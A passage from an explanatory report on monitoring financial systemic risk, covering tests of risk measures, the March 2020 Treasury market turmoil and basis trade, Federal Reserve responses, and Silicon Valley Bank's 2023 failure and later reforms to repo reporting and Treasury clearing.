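| ΔCoVaR | Share prices | Finding firms whose bad weeks coincide with the system's |
| Forward ΔCoVaR | Size, leverage and short-term funding | Finding firms where risk is building up |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | Total credit and GDP | Detecting a build-up over several years |
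| Stress index | Interest rates and market volatility | Judging present stress |

### A test of nineteen measures

In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) made the broadest early comparison of whether such measures help predict damage to the economy. They tested 19 measures on American data from 1946 to 2011, and ten on shorter records from Britain and the euro area. The measures included CoVaR but not SRISK.

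They first removed the part of industrial production that its own past could predict. They then estimated how the 20th percentile of the remainder, one quarter ahead, varied with each measure. Results fall below that percentile one time in five, so the test was about bad outcomes rather than average ones. To imitate real forecasting, they estimated each relationship using only data from before each forecast date.

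Many measures performed well when Giglio and colleagues fitted them to the full record, but few did in real forecasts. Only two, both based on the volatility of financial firms' shares, gave significant forecasts of industrial production in every region and period. Even these two failed to forecast some other economic indicators. The volatility of other companies' shares had no such predictive power, which suggests that the results reflected something particular to finance.

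Combining the measures worked better. Giglio and colleagues built an index that gives more weight to measures with a stronger link to bad outcomes. Compared with using the historical 20th percentile, the index reduced forecast errors by 6 to 15 percent in the United States and by 1 to 5 percent in Britain and the euro area. The improvement remained when they left out the data after 2007. This supports Bisias and colleagues' case for using many measures, though most of the forecast error remained. A forecast one quarter ahead also leaves little time to raise banks' capital.

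### Too few crises to learn from

Brownlees and Engle replied that the long American sample contained only three financial crises: the savings and loan crisis around 1990, Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and 2007 to 2009. They would expect measures of systemic risk to predict little in a period with so few systemic crises. But this argument also weakens their own finding that rising SRISK predicted lower industrial production and higher unemployment up to a year ahead, because they used data from 2003 to 2012, which include just one American crisis.

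Studying many countries gives researchers more cases, but the cases are not fully independent, since a large share of the crises in rich countries began in 2007 and 2008. The countries also differ in how their banks work and how well they record lending.

With so few crises to learn from, a complicated model can easily fit details peculiar to past ones. When Giglio and colleagues put all the measures into one ordinary regression, it fitted the past data best but forecast extremely badly. Machine learning models can find more complex patterns than a regression, so they run the same risk unless researchers restrict them heavily and test them on crises left out of the training data. More data is available for predicting market strain, which varies every day, than for predicting banking crises. Aldasoro and colleagues keep their indicators simple partly to avoid fitting the peculiarities of past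 crises. They found that combining debt with property prices improved the warnings, and that households' debt payments relative to income did especially well as a single indicator.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose a country has four crises in a century, and an indicator should give a signal in each of the three years before a crisis. An alarm would then be right in 12 years and wrong in the other 88. If the alarm is on in 67 percent of the 12 years and 11 percent of the 88, which is close to the credit gap's record, it is right in about eight years and wrong in about ten, so more than half of the alarms are false.

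How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what officials do in response. Asking banks for more data costs little, so it makes sense even if most alarms are false. Forcing every bank to hold much more capital could reduce lending for years. But missing a crisis can also be costly. Drehmann and colleagues put the loss of output in the worst-hit rich countries at more than 10 percent of annual GDP over 2008 to 2010. Aldasoro and colleagues think there is too little experience to weigh these costs precisely. They required each indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises, then chose the threshold with the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct signals.

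A correct warning can look false for years. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted the Bank for International Settlements as finding that the credit-to-GDP gap had sometimes signaled a crisis four or more years ahead. An official who acted on such an early signal would have spent those years restricting loans that borrowers were still repaying.

Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings of crises that officials prevented. Giglio and colleagues found that high readings tended to come before large cuts in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. If a cut prevents a downturn, the alarm looks false and the indicator seems less accurate than it was. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut, so people can defend a bad indicator with the same argument.

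### When a measure becomes a target

Firms could game SRISK if regulators used it to set capital requirements, much as banks can game a familiar stress test. SRISK omits debts that a firm keeps off its balance sheet, as Brownlees and Engle acknowledge. If the firm with an SRISK of $44.4 billion moved $200 billion of debt and the matching assets into a separate company that it still had to support, its SRISK would fall by $16 billion, even if investors saw no change in its risk and its share price stayed the same.

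Banks can also exploit the choice of denominator. A bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by switching to assets the rules treat as safe, without reducing its total debt. Brownlees and Engle cite research that compared SRISK with regulators' stress tests. The two ranked American banks similarly when the researchers measured capital shortages against total assets, but quite differently when they used risk-weighted assets.

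The credit gap is harder to manipulate because one bank has little effect on a whole country's credit. Drehmann and colleagues looked for this quality, among others, in an indicator. They still advised against using the credit gap to set banks' capital automatically, since every indicator they tried gave some false signals.

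## March 2020: the turmoil in the Treasury market

Frightened investors usually buy US Treasury bonds, and at first they did so in response to the coronavirus. The yield on ten-year Treasuries, which falls when their price rises, hit a record low of about 0.5 percent on March 9, 2020, according to FXStreet's *US FOMC Minutes Preview* (2020). Over the next nine days it rose by 0.64 percentage points while share prices kept falling. The economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen pointed out in *The Treasury market in spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (2021) that this is the reverse of the normal pattern in a panic.

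A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 6 percent. Investors needed cash so badly that they were selling the asset they normally buy in a crisis, faster than securities dealers could find buyers. The monitoring that regulators had built since 2010 covered banks best, but the sellers were mostly foreign central banks, mutual funds and hedge funds. Many of the hedge funds were unwinding a strategy called the basis trade.

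### How the basis trade works

Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers often prefer Treasury futures to the bonds themselves. A futures contract is an agreement to buy a bond on a later date at a price set today, so it requires little cash upfront. In the late 2010s, demand for futures pushed their price slightly above that of the bonds. A hedge fund could earn the difference by buying a bond, selling a futures contract on it, and holding the bond until the delivery date, when the two prices meet. In *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect*, Barth and Kahn (2021) compare the funds to warehouses that store Treasuries for the buyers of futures.

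The difference is tiny, so the fund borrows nearly all the money through repo. Suppose it buys $1 billion of bonds and sells futures on them, for delivery in three months, at $1.005 billion. With a 2 percent haircut, it puts in $20 million and borrows $980 million. It also posts $10 million of margin with the futures clearing house. If the loan costs $4 million in interest, the fund makes $1 million (ignoring the interest the bonds pay). That is 0.1 percent of the bonds' price, but 3.3 percent in three months on the $30 million the fund put in.

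The profit is almost certain if the fund can hold its position until delivery. But suppose markets turn volatile and the clearing house doubles the required margin, so the fund must post another $10 million. The futures price also rises 0.5 percent more than the bond price, and the fund loses $5 million. The fund now needs $15 million at once, half of what it originally put in.

If it has no spare cash, it has to shrink the trade. It has $25 million left after the loss, and each $1 billion of bonds now requires $40 million.

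| | Fund's own money | Needed per $1 billion of bonds | Bonds it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 million | $30 million | $1,000 million |
| After the margin doubles and prices move 0.5 percent | $25 million | $40 million | $625 million |
| After prices move another 0.5 percent | $21.9 million | $40 million | $547 million |

The fund must sell $375 million of bonds and buy back the matching futures. These trades lower the price of the bonds and raise the price of the futures, which widens the gap for every other fund with the same trade. The fund can also need more cash for a few hours, because it pays losses on futures in cash every day but gets cash from a gain on the bonds only when the repo lender renews the loan at the higher price.

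The actual increase in margins was usually smaller. Barth and Kahn found that between February 28 and March 16, 2020, margins on futures for the longest bonds more than doubled, but margins on the shorter-dated futures that hedge funds mostly used rose by a little over 30 percent. With a 30 percent increase, the fund in the example would need $8 million and have to sell about $240 million of bonds.

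At its peak the trade involved $400 billion to $500 billion of Treasuries and used more than a quarter of dealers' repo lending. Rules written after 2008 may have helped move it out of the banks. A bank that must hold capital equal to 5 percent of its assets can be leveraged at most 20 to 1, while a 2 percent haircut lets a hedge fund reach 50 to 1.

### The repo spike of September 2019

Six months before the pandemic, officials had a reason to look into hedge funds' borrowing. On September 17, 2019, the average interest rate on overnight Treasury repos jumped from a little over 2 percent to more than 5 percent. Companies had just taken cash out of banks and money market funds to pay their taxes, and investors had to pay for a large batch of new Treasuries on the same day. The fund in the example would have paid about $82,000 extra for each day at the higher rate, and about twelve such days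 would have wiped out its entire profit.

The New York Fed began lending through repos that morning. In October the Federal Reserve also started buying $60 billion of short-term Treasury bills a month to increase banks' reserves, the money they keep at the central bank. In January 2020, Fed Chair Powell said the plan had provided ample reserves and kept interest rates under control (Federal Reserve, *Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2020). Many of his colleagues expected to scale back or phase out the repo lending, according to minutes quoted in FA Magazine's *Fed officials saw their policy appropriate for a time amid risks* (2020).

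Economists at the Bank for International Settlements gave a less reassuring explanation in the bank's quarterly review of December 2019. They pointed out that the American repo market had come to depend on four large banks as its lenders of last resort in practice, and that hedge funds' growing demand for repo loans had probably made the spike worse. This warning should have led someone to ask how much hedge funds were borrowing, from whom and for how long, but no authority regularly collected that information for repos arranged outside a clearing house.

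The Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2019 still described leverage at large banks and dealers as low. Hedge funds' short positions in Treasury futures, a rough guide to the size of the basis trade, had peaked at more than $800 billion earlier that year and still stood at $774 billion in mid-February 2020. The Federal Reserve had addressed the shortage of cash by supplying more reserves, but this had not reduced the funds' need for cash, and steadier repo rates may even have made the trade more attractive.

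### From March 9 to March 31

| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The ten-year yield reaches its record low |
| 11 | The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for 30-year bonds is the widest on record |
| 12–13 | The New York Fed offers $1.5 trillion of repo loans for one and three months, then buys $37 billion of Treasuries |
| 15 | The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates almost to zero and announces purchases of at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds |
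| 17–18 | It revives three lending facilities from 2008; the ten-year yield peaks |
| 19 | It raises Treasury purchases to $75 billion a day, and yields start to fall |
| 23 | It removes the limit on its purchases |
| 31 | It offers foreign central banks repo loans, so that they can raise dollars without selling their Treasuries |

The worst trouble was in older Treasuries. Investors who wanted safety bought the newest bonds, which are the easiest to resell, while those who needed cash sold older ones. Lorie Logan, who ran the Federal Reserve's market operations, told colleagues that several large dealers had stopped quoting prices for the older bonds, according to the Fed's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*. The transcript became public in January 2026, after a five-year lag that Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026)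 describes as customary.

Foreign investors reduced their Treasury holdings by about $257 billion in March, including $147 billion by central banks and other official bodies. Mutual funds sold Treasuries to pay investors who were withdrawing their money. Barth and Kahn estimate that the hedge funds with the largest basis trades sold between $91 billion and $105 billion of bonds from the end of February to the end of March.

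Officials first tried to help dealers by lending to them. Dealers took only about $100 billion of the $1.5 trillion in repo loans on offer, and trading improved only briefly. Logan concluded that dealers did not want to hold more bonds even if they could easily borrow the money to buy them. One likely reason was the leverage rule for banks, which requires as much capital for a Treasury bond as for any other asset. Under a 5 percent rule, a dealer that buys $1 billion of Treasuries with borrowed money needs another $50 million of capital, however cheap the loan. Buying bonds from the dealer, unlike lending to it, removes them from its balance sheet and makes room for more.

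On Friday, March 13, the New York Fed therefore bought $37 billion of Treasuries, three times as much as on any earlier day. The committee met by video that Sunday morning, because Powell thought it unwise to wait for the regular meeting that week. Logan thought the proposed $500 billion was probably about right, but she was not sure. Neel Kashkari, by then president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether the purchases could be unlimited, and Logan replied that the draft statement already suggested the committee would respond to events. The members compromised by changing the amount to "at least" $500 billion. The Federal Reserve ended up buying about $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter, most of it in the last two weeks of March.

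The announcement alone did not stop the selling. Yields kept rising until March 18 and began to fall when daily purchases jumped on March 19, which is one reason Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) credits the purchases themselves. *Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* says, "You can stop a run buying nothing!" and adds that providing liquidity takes much larger purchases. A believable promise can persuade lenders in a run to stay, but a hedge fund with a margin call due that afternoon, or a central bank that needs dollars to support its currency, has to sell no matter what the Federal Reserve promises to do next month.

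There was also a run that month on prime money market funds, which lend to companies and banks. At the Sunday meeting, Andreas Lehnert, the head of the Federal Reserve's financial stability division, said that a run on the funds was not yet a feature of the crisis. Logan had already told the meeting that investors were taking money out of money funds, and Robert Kaplan of the Dallas reserve bank had heard from contacts to expect a run that week. The President's Working Group later reported that investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30 percent of assets, from prime funds for institutions between March 11 and 24. Under rules adopted after 2008, a fund could charge fees or suspend withdrawals when its easily sold assets ran low, which gave investors a reason to leave before that happened.

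By the end of March, trading conditions had improved but were not back to normal, especially for the longest bonds, according to The DESK's *Fed's Treasury Market Practices Group sheds light on March liquidity crisis*.

### What officials could see at the time

In March 2020 officials acted within days with only a rough idea of who was selling Treasuries, whereas in 2008 they had often known what was wrong with a firm and not acted.

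| Source | What it covered | When officials had the figures for mid-March |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and calls with dealers | Trading conditions | The same day |
| Office of Financial Research | Repos through the clearing house | The next day |
| CFTC | Hedge funds' futures positions each Tuesday | Three days later |
| Treasury survey of foreign holdings | Purchases and sales by country | Mid-May |
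| Form PF | Hedge funds' bonds, leverage and repos without a clearing house | End of May |

The daily repo data, which the Office of Financial Research had started collecting only five months earlier, showed interest rates rising for hedge funds. But most of the funds' repo borrowing did not go through the clearing house, and for that part officials in March had only the filings for the end of 2019. Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2022) write in *LTCM Redux?* that even the agencies overseeing the markets could not tell at the time whether hedge funds were still buying Treasuries or had pulled back, or why.

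At the March 15 meeting, Logan correctly named hedge funds with margin calls among the sellers, along with foreign reserve managers and other asset managers. Nobody gave a figure for any of these groups or mentioned the Office of Financial Research or the FSOC, although Congress had created both to find risks outside the banks. Governor Michelle Bowman told the committee that its regular assessments of financial stability had not revealed any major systemic risks, apart from moderate concerns about corporate debt.

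The missing data did less harm than the lack of a map of Lehman's derivatives had done in 2008. The Federal Reserve could buy Treasuries without knowing who had sold them to the dealers, and the failed repo offers showed within two days that it needed to. Still, if officials had known how many sellers needed cash immediately, they would have had less reason to expect much from an announcement, and might have begun buying $75 billion a day on Monday instead of Thursday. The data would have been more useful in 2019, when there was time to ask the funds to borrow less or to borrow for longer terms.

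Economic forecasting was much less successful. Federal Reserve staff gave the committee two scenarios that Sunday, with unemployment reaching 4.3 percent in the milder one and passing 6.5 percent by the end of the year in the worse one. Private forecasts were closer to the milder scenario. Unemployment was above 14 percent in April. The staff had warned that their milder scenario might not be severe enough, and several officials argued for acting on the worst case because nobody could calculate the odds, which was a sound way to use a forecast they could not trust.

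### The dispute over hedge funds

In *Chartbook Newsletter # 5*, Tooze calls the role of hedge funds the most contentious part of the story. In April 2020 Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that margin calls had forced basis traders to sell and that these sales had worsened the turmoil. Barth and Kahn agree that the traders sold a lot of bonds but doubt that they were the main cause.

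Barth and Kahn's best evidence is the price of the bonds that basis traders favor. A seller of futures can deliver only certain bonds, and basis traders concentrate on the one that is cheapest to deliver. If their selling had caused the turmoil, that bond should have become cheaper compared with similar bonds that nobody could deliver. Instead, it became more expensive. Barth and Kahn conclude that the unwinding of the trade was "likely a consequence rather than the primary cause of the stress".

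This is good evidence that basis traders did not flood the market for the particular bonds they held. It is weaker evidence about the market as a whole, because dealers have limited room on their balance sheets. A dealer that buys $5 billion of bonds from a hedge fund has less room for bonds that a foreign central bank wants to sell, even if the hedge fund's bonds are easier to resell. But the size of the sales supports Barth and Kahn, because foreign investors' holdings fell by roughly two and a half times as much as the large basis traders sold.

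Kruttli and colleagues used the confidential filings to study why hedge funds sold. The average fund that traded Treasuries lost about 7 percent in March and cut its positions by around 20 percent. Its repo borrowing and haircuts hardly changed, so it did not lose its lenders the way Bear Stearns had in 2008. The largest dealers, which face the strictest rules, lent their hedge fund clients 11 to 13 percent more than other dealers did. Investors did not empty the funds either. The typical fund had at least 30 days' notice before anyone could withdraw the first 1 percent of its capital.

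The funds instead seem to have sold mainly out of caution. Those with tighter internal limits on losses, or with investors who could withdraw their money sooner, cut their positions more. Basis traders faced more outside pressure than the other funds, with higher haircuts, shorter loans and margin calls on their futures.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that capital rules stopped dealers from supporting the market. The Federal Reserve's Richard Clarida partly endorsed that view at the March 15 meeting. The results and the view could both be right if dealers kept lending to established clients but refused to buy more bonds for themselves. The filings describe the funds' positions at the end of March, two weeks after the Federal Reserve stepped in, so they could miss a few days in mid-March when repo loans were harder to get.

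In its November 2020 review, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, described a general rush for cash and blamed no single group. It said that fund withdrawals, margin calls and hedge funds' sales all added to the pressure, and that dealers could not or would not absorb the selling. The Board thought the stress would very likely have got much worse if central banks had not intervened.

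Barth and Kahn agree on this last point. In their model, falling prices force hedge funds to sell, which lowers prices further, and they think the Federal Reserve probably interrupted such a spiral. The basis trade therefore looks like a serious vulnerability even if it was not the main source of the selling, and a monitor who had measured it in 2019 would have been right to worry.

### The response compared with 2008

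Kashkari, who had helped write the Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo in 2008, told the committee on March 15 that officials in that crisis had always been slow and timid because they kept wondering whether the worst was over. He argued that this time officials should risk doing too much.

The Federal Reserve revived several of the lending programmes it had created during the 2008 panic. The new versions did not generally open sooner after their announcement than the originals had.

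| Programme | Days from announcement to opening, 2008 | Days from announcement to opening, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash loans to securities dealers | 1 | 3 |
| Loans to banks buying assets from money market funds | 3 | 5 |
| Purchases of commercial paper | 20 | 28 |
| Loans to investors in asset-backed securities (first loans) | 120 | 94 |

Officials saved time by deciding faster. They announced the commercial paper programme 22 days after Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008, but only eight days after yields began to rise in March 2020. They announced the loans to dealers that same day in 2020, whereas the 2008 loans had come seven months after the first panic in money markets. Investors already knew what these programmes did, so the announcements probably calmed some of them before any money moved.

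The 2008 programme for buying commercial paper still needed changes. Lehnert explained at the meeting that it had bought only the safest paper, and that the riskier part of the market had since grown a lot and was now under the most pressure. Powell told the committee that staff were working on the programmes but could not have them ready that day.

The committee also discussed reviving auctions of loans to banks, which had worked well in 2008 because a bank that joined an auction did not look desperate. Randal Quarles, the governor responsible for supervision, wanted to try the ordinary discount window first, with a lower interest rate and loans of up to 90 days. He put the odds that this would work at about 60–40. Banks' borrowing from the window rose to around $50 billion by late March, and the Federal Reserve never brought the auctions back.

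Officials had most of the legal power they needed. The Federal Reserve can buy Treasuries and federally guaranteed mortgage bonds on its own authority. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, it has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending to firms other than banks. It can no longer rescue a single firm, as it did Bear Stearns, but it can still lend to whole markets. The Secretary approved the emergency lending programmes within days, and the Treasury put up $10 billion to cover possible losses on the programme for commercial paper and another $10 billion for the one supporting money market funds.

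Congress also acted faster than in 2008. On March 27 it passed a $2.2 trillion relief law that included up to $454 billion to support Federal Reserve lending. The law temporarily restored the Treasury's power to guarantee money market funds, a power it had used in 2008 and then lost. Politicians agreed on a rescue more easily because a virus was to blame, so Congress may not act as quickly in a crisis caused by financial firms.

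### Whether the stress tests kept the banks safe

No large American bank failed or suffered a run in 2020. Large banks entered the year with far more capital than before the 2008 crisis, and savers moved money into them. Banks also provided the cash when companies drew heavily on their credit lines.

At the March 15 meeting, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed complained that banks had plenty of capital and cash but seemed to be hoarding both. He also wanted regulators to tell banks to stop buying back their own shares, recalling that in the last crisis banks had paid out money to shareholders and then needed public capital. Several colleagues supported a halt. That evening the eight largest banks said they would suspend buybacks until the middle of the year.

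The annual stress test was already under way, using a scenario published by the Federal Reserve in February in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. By April the actual rate was well above that, so passing the test would have shown only that a bank could survive a milder recession than the current one. The Federal Reserve completed the test anyway but added a "sensitivity analysis" with three possible paths for the pandemic: a quick recovery, a slow one, and a second slump after a partial recovery. In these paths, unemployment peaked at between 15.6 and 19.5 percent.

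In the results, published on June 25, the banks' combined loan losses ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12 percent to 9.5 percent in the quick-recovery scenario and 7.7 percent in the double-slump scenario. Most banks stayed well above the minimum, but several came close to it in the two worse scenarios. The Federal Reserve then barred large banks from buying back shares in the third quarter and capped their dividends.

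The Federal Reserve did not say which banks had come close to the minimum capital level. Unlike in 2009, officials had not promised public money to cover any shortage, so naming weak banks could have started a run. But investors learned much less than they had from the SCAP. A second round of tests in December, when the outlook was better, included results for each bank.

Supporters of the stress tests can point to March 2020. In Duke University's *Hedge Fund Trading and Funding During the March 2020 US Treasury Market* (2021), a summary of their research, Kruttli and colleagues observe that big dealers did not face significant run risk, unlike in 2008, and kept lending to hedge funds. They think stricter rules, more disclosure and annual stress tests may have made the dealers less inclined to hoard cash. They also mention the Federal Reserve's loans to dealers and the temporary exemption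 of Treasuries from the leverage rule, so their evidence does not separate the effect of regulation from that of these emergency measures.

The losses in the June analysis did not occur. The analysis had left out government payments to households, extra unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses, which helped people and firms repay their banks. Large banks set aside huge sums for bad loans in the first half of 2020 and took much of that money back into profit the following year. The recession therefore did not test whether the banks' capital was sufficient, just as the 2009 fall in house prices, which was milder than feared, had not tested the SCAP.

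The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. In the first half of March, before Congress had passed its relief law and when nobody knew how large the losses would be, lenders and depositors stayed with the big banks. The capital that the stress tests had helped build up is a likely reason. The rescue better explains why the banks hardly needed to use that capital over the following year. Neither explains the trouble with Treasuries, because the tests measured whether a bank could absorb losses, not whether its dealers would keep buying bonds when investors were selling heavily.

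## Bank runs, repairs and staff cuts, 2021 to 2026

Large American banks came through 2020 well, but their stress tests had prepared them for recessions in which interest rates fall. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates faster than it had in four decades. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the country's sixteenth-largest bank, failed two days after announcing a loss on its bonds.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

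SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. They raised a great deal of money in 2020 and 2021 and deposited it at SVB, whose assets tripled in two years from $71 billion to $211 billion. SVB put much of the money into long-term Treasuries and federally guaranteed mortgage bonds. These carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise because investors can buy new bonds that pay more.

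A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays $1.50 a year falls in price to about $80 if investors can earn 4 percent elsewhere. A bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can still record it at $100. Such a bank might have $100 of these bonds, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If depositors stay and accept little interest, the bank eventually gets its $100 back. But for every $1 they withdraw, it has to sell bonds recorded at $1.25. Once they have withdrawn $32, about a third of the deposits, its capital is gone.

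At the end of 2022, SVB had about $16 billion of capital and a loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. It had not deducted the loss from its capital, but the figure was in its published accounts.

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, SVB said that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, and California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in 2008, had lost $16.7 billion of deposits in about ten days.

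Deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer, and 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Many customers also shared investors, who told them to withdraw their money, which customers could do online in minutes. SVB had prepared little for emergency borrowing. It had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's discount window in 2022, and it could not move enough collateral there in time.

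SVB's bond losses were not unusual. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru estimated that a tenth of American banks had larger unrecorded losses than SVB and a tenth had less capital, but only 1 percent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. A monitor who ranked banks by either losses or capital would have had hundreds of banks to check, but ranking them by losses and uninsured deposits together would have put SVB near the top.

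### What supervisors saw and did

Seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. His team blamed SVB's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The team added that looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the supervisors' job harder.

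SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, supervisors criticised how it tested its ability to survive a loss of funding. In August 2022, they rated its governance as deficient and started to prepare an enforcement agreement, which they had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were still planning to lower its rating for that risk when it failed.

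In April 2022 the bank's model showed that higher rates would hurt its income too much, so managers made the risk look smaller by changing the model's assumption about how long deposits would stay. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, and it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether its cash would last.

Others saw the general danger. In mid-February, Federal Reserve staff used SVB as an example in a presentation to the Board on interest-rate risk. On March 6, two days before SVB's announcement, FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg said in a speech that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities. Supervisors spent months documenting SVB's weakness, but depositors acted on it in a day. Similarly, no agency had required Lehman Brothers to change when it failed its liquidity tests in 2008, though SVB's supervisors could not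 argue that the bank was another agency's responsibility.

The review's evidence is strongest on these delays because the supervisors' own letters record them. Its claim that supervisory culture changed is harder to check because it relies partly on interviews with staff, who described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was the work of a single Board member and called for an independent review.

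### Exempt from a test it might have passed

The 2018 law that raised the threshold for annual stress tests to $250 billion also led the Federal Reserve to loosen other rules for banks of SVB's size. Because of less frequent testing and a transition period, SVB would not have taken its first stress test until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

Taking the test earlier might not have helped SVB. In the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term interest rates were close to zero and long-term rates fell. If the yield on the ten-year bond in the example drops to 0.75 percent, its price rises to about $107, so the test would have shown a gain on the assets that ruined SVB. In 2023 the Federal Reserve also included a market shock with higher inflation, but applied it only to the trading books of the largest banks.

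The looser liquidity rules probably mattered more. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that SVB would have fallen 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, so supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on. But meeting the requirement would not have saved SVB once the run began. The rule is based on ordinary companies withdrawing 40 percent of most uninsured deposits within 30 days, while SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85 percent of all its deposits in two days.

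### The guarantee and the loans at face value

On Sunday, March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had suffered its own run. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, including uninsured ones. The law allowed this only if the agencies judged that the failures threatened the whole financial system. They reached that judgment about SVB within a weekend, although the bank had been too small for the annual stress test.

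The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against Treasuries and similar bonds, with $25 billion from the Treasury to cover possible losses. It valued the bonds at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a market value of $80, the opposite of a haircut. The loans let banks avoid selling bonds at a loss. Some of these banks would have had little or no capital if their assets had been valued at market prices.

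The measures slowed the withdrawals but did not save First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits and low-yielding loans. Regulators seized it on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan.

In 2024, a year after the 2023 bank runs, the Federal Reserve filled part of the gap in its stress tests by running an exploratory test alongside the main one, with rising interest rates and a sudden increase in the cost of deposits. It published only totals for the banking system and did not use the results to set capital requirements.

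### Seeing the rest of the repo market

Unlike SVB's figures, the lending behind the Treasury turmoil of March 2020 had not been public, and regulators took almost five years to start collecting daily data on it. In January 2023, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) proposed collecting daily data on uncleared bilateral repos. Large dealers began reporting in December 2024, and a second group of firms was due to start on April 1, 2025.

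The collection added more than $5 trillion of repo to the $7 trillion officials could already see, according to the Office of Financial Research (OFR)'s *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. By the next day, the OFR can now see most of what hedge funds borrow directly from dealers, including the haircuts. In a 2022 pilot, its researchers found that more than 70 percent of uncleared Treasury repos had no haircut. Some dealers protected themselves in other ways, such as by taking margin on a client's whole portfolio, but the finding showed that a fund could borrow with even less of its own money than the usual examples assume.

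Repo data show what a fund borrows, but not its futures positions or spare cash. To judge whether the fund could meet a margin call, analysts have to combine repo data with records from the CFTC and the SEC. In 2023 the OFR opened the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a shared computing platform for this kind of work, but closed it in fiscal 2025, the year the new repo data began to arrive.

Reporting of Treasury trades also improved. Securities dealers had reported their trades since 2017, and large banks joined them in September 2022. From March 2024 the public could see individual trades in the newest Treasuries at the end of each day. An SEC rule would have made high-speed trading firms and some hedge funds register as dealers, and so report their trades too, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in November 2024.

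The SEC also sped up reporting on Form PF, the confidential filing in which hedge funds describe their borrowing. Since December 2023, large funds have had to report extreme losses or a steep rise in margin within 72 hours. If such a rule had been in force on March 9, 2020, officials could have learned by the end of that week which funds were short of cash.

### Moving Treasury trades into clearing houses

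In December 2023 the SEC also decided to move most trades in Treasuries, including repos, into clearing houses. One purpose was to free up dealers' balance sheet space, which had run short in March 2020. If a dealer borrows $10 billion overnight from a money market fund and lends it to a hedge fund, a 5 percent leverage rule means it must hold $500 million of capital against the loan. If both repos go through the same clearing house and end on the same day, the dealer can offset them and needs almost no capital. Clearing also sets a minimum margin for funds and lets regulators see the trades in one place.

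But clearing concentrates risk in the clearing house, and clearing houses demand more margin when markets are volatile. Such margin calls helped force asset sales in March 2020.

In 2025 the SEC put off both compliance deadlines by a year. Firms must now clear eligible purchases and sales from December 31, 2026, and eligible repos from June 30, 2027, according to the SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation*. The SEC has also approved two competitors to the existing clearing house, run by the exchange companies CME and ICE. According to a presentation to a Treasury Department advisory committee, they were expected to bring more competition and better risk management.

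In April 2026 the SEC approved an arrangement that lets two clearing houses take account of clients' offsetting positions in bonds and futures when they calculate margin. This suits the basis trade, in which a fund's losses on futures are usually offset by gains on its bonds. If a fund's margin requirement for a $1 billion trade falls from $30 million to $20 million, the fund will face smaller margin calls. But it could also use the same $30 million to hold $1.5 billion of bonds, and would then have more to sell if margins went back up.

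The SEC has also been adding exemptions. One covers certain private funds that clear through their own subsidiary. According to Markets Media's *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing*, it is meant to help those funds use central clearing. EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) reported that on October 30, 2026, the SEC excluded some repos with foreign clients and between companies in the same group. There are practical reasons for this, since a repo within one group may pose little risk to anyone else. But each exemption leaves more of the market outside the clearing houses, where the OFR's data collection is the main way to see it.

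### The Treasury market in April 2025

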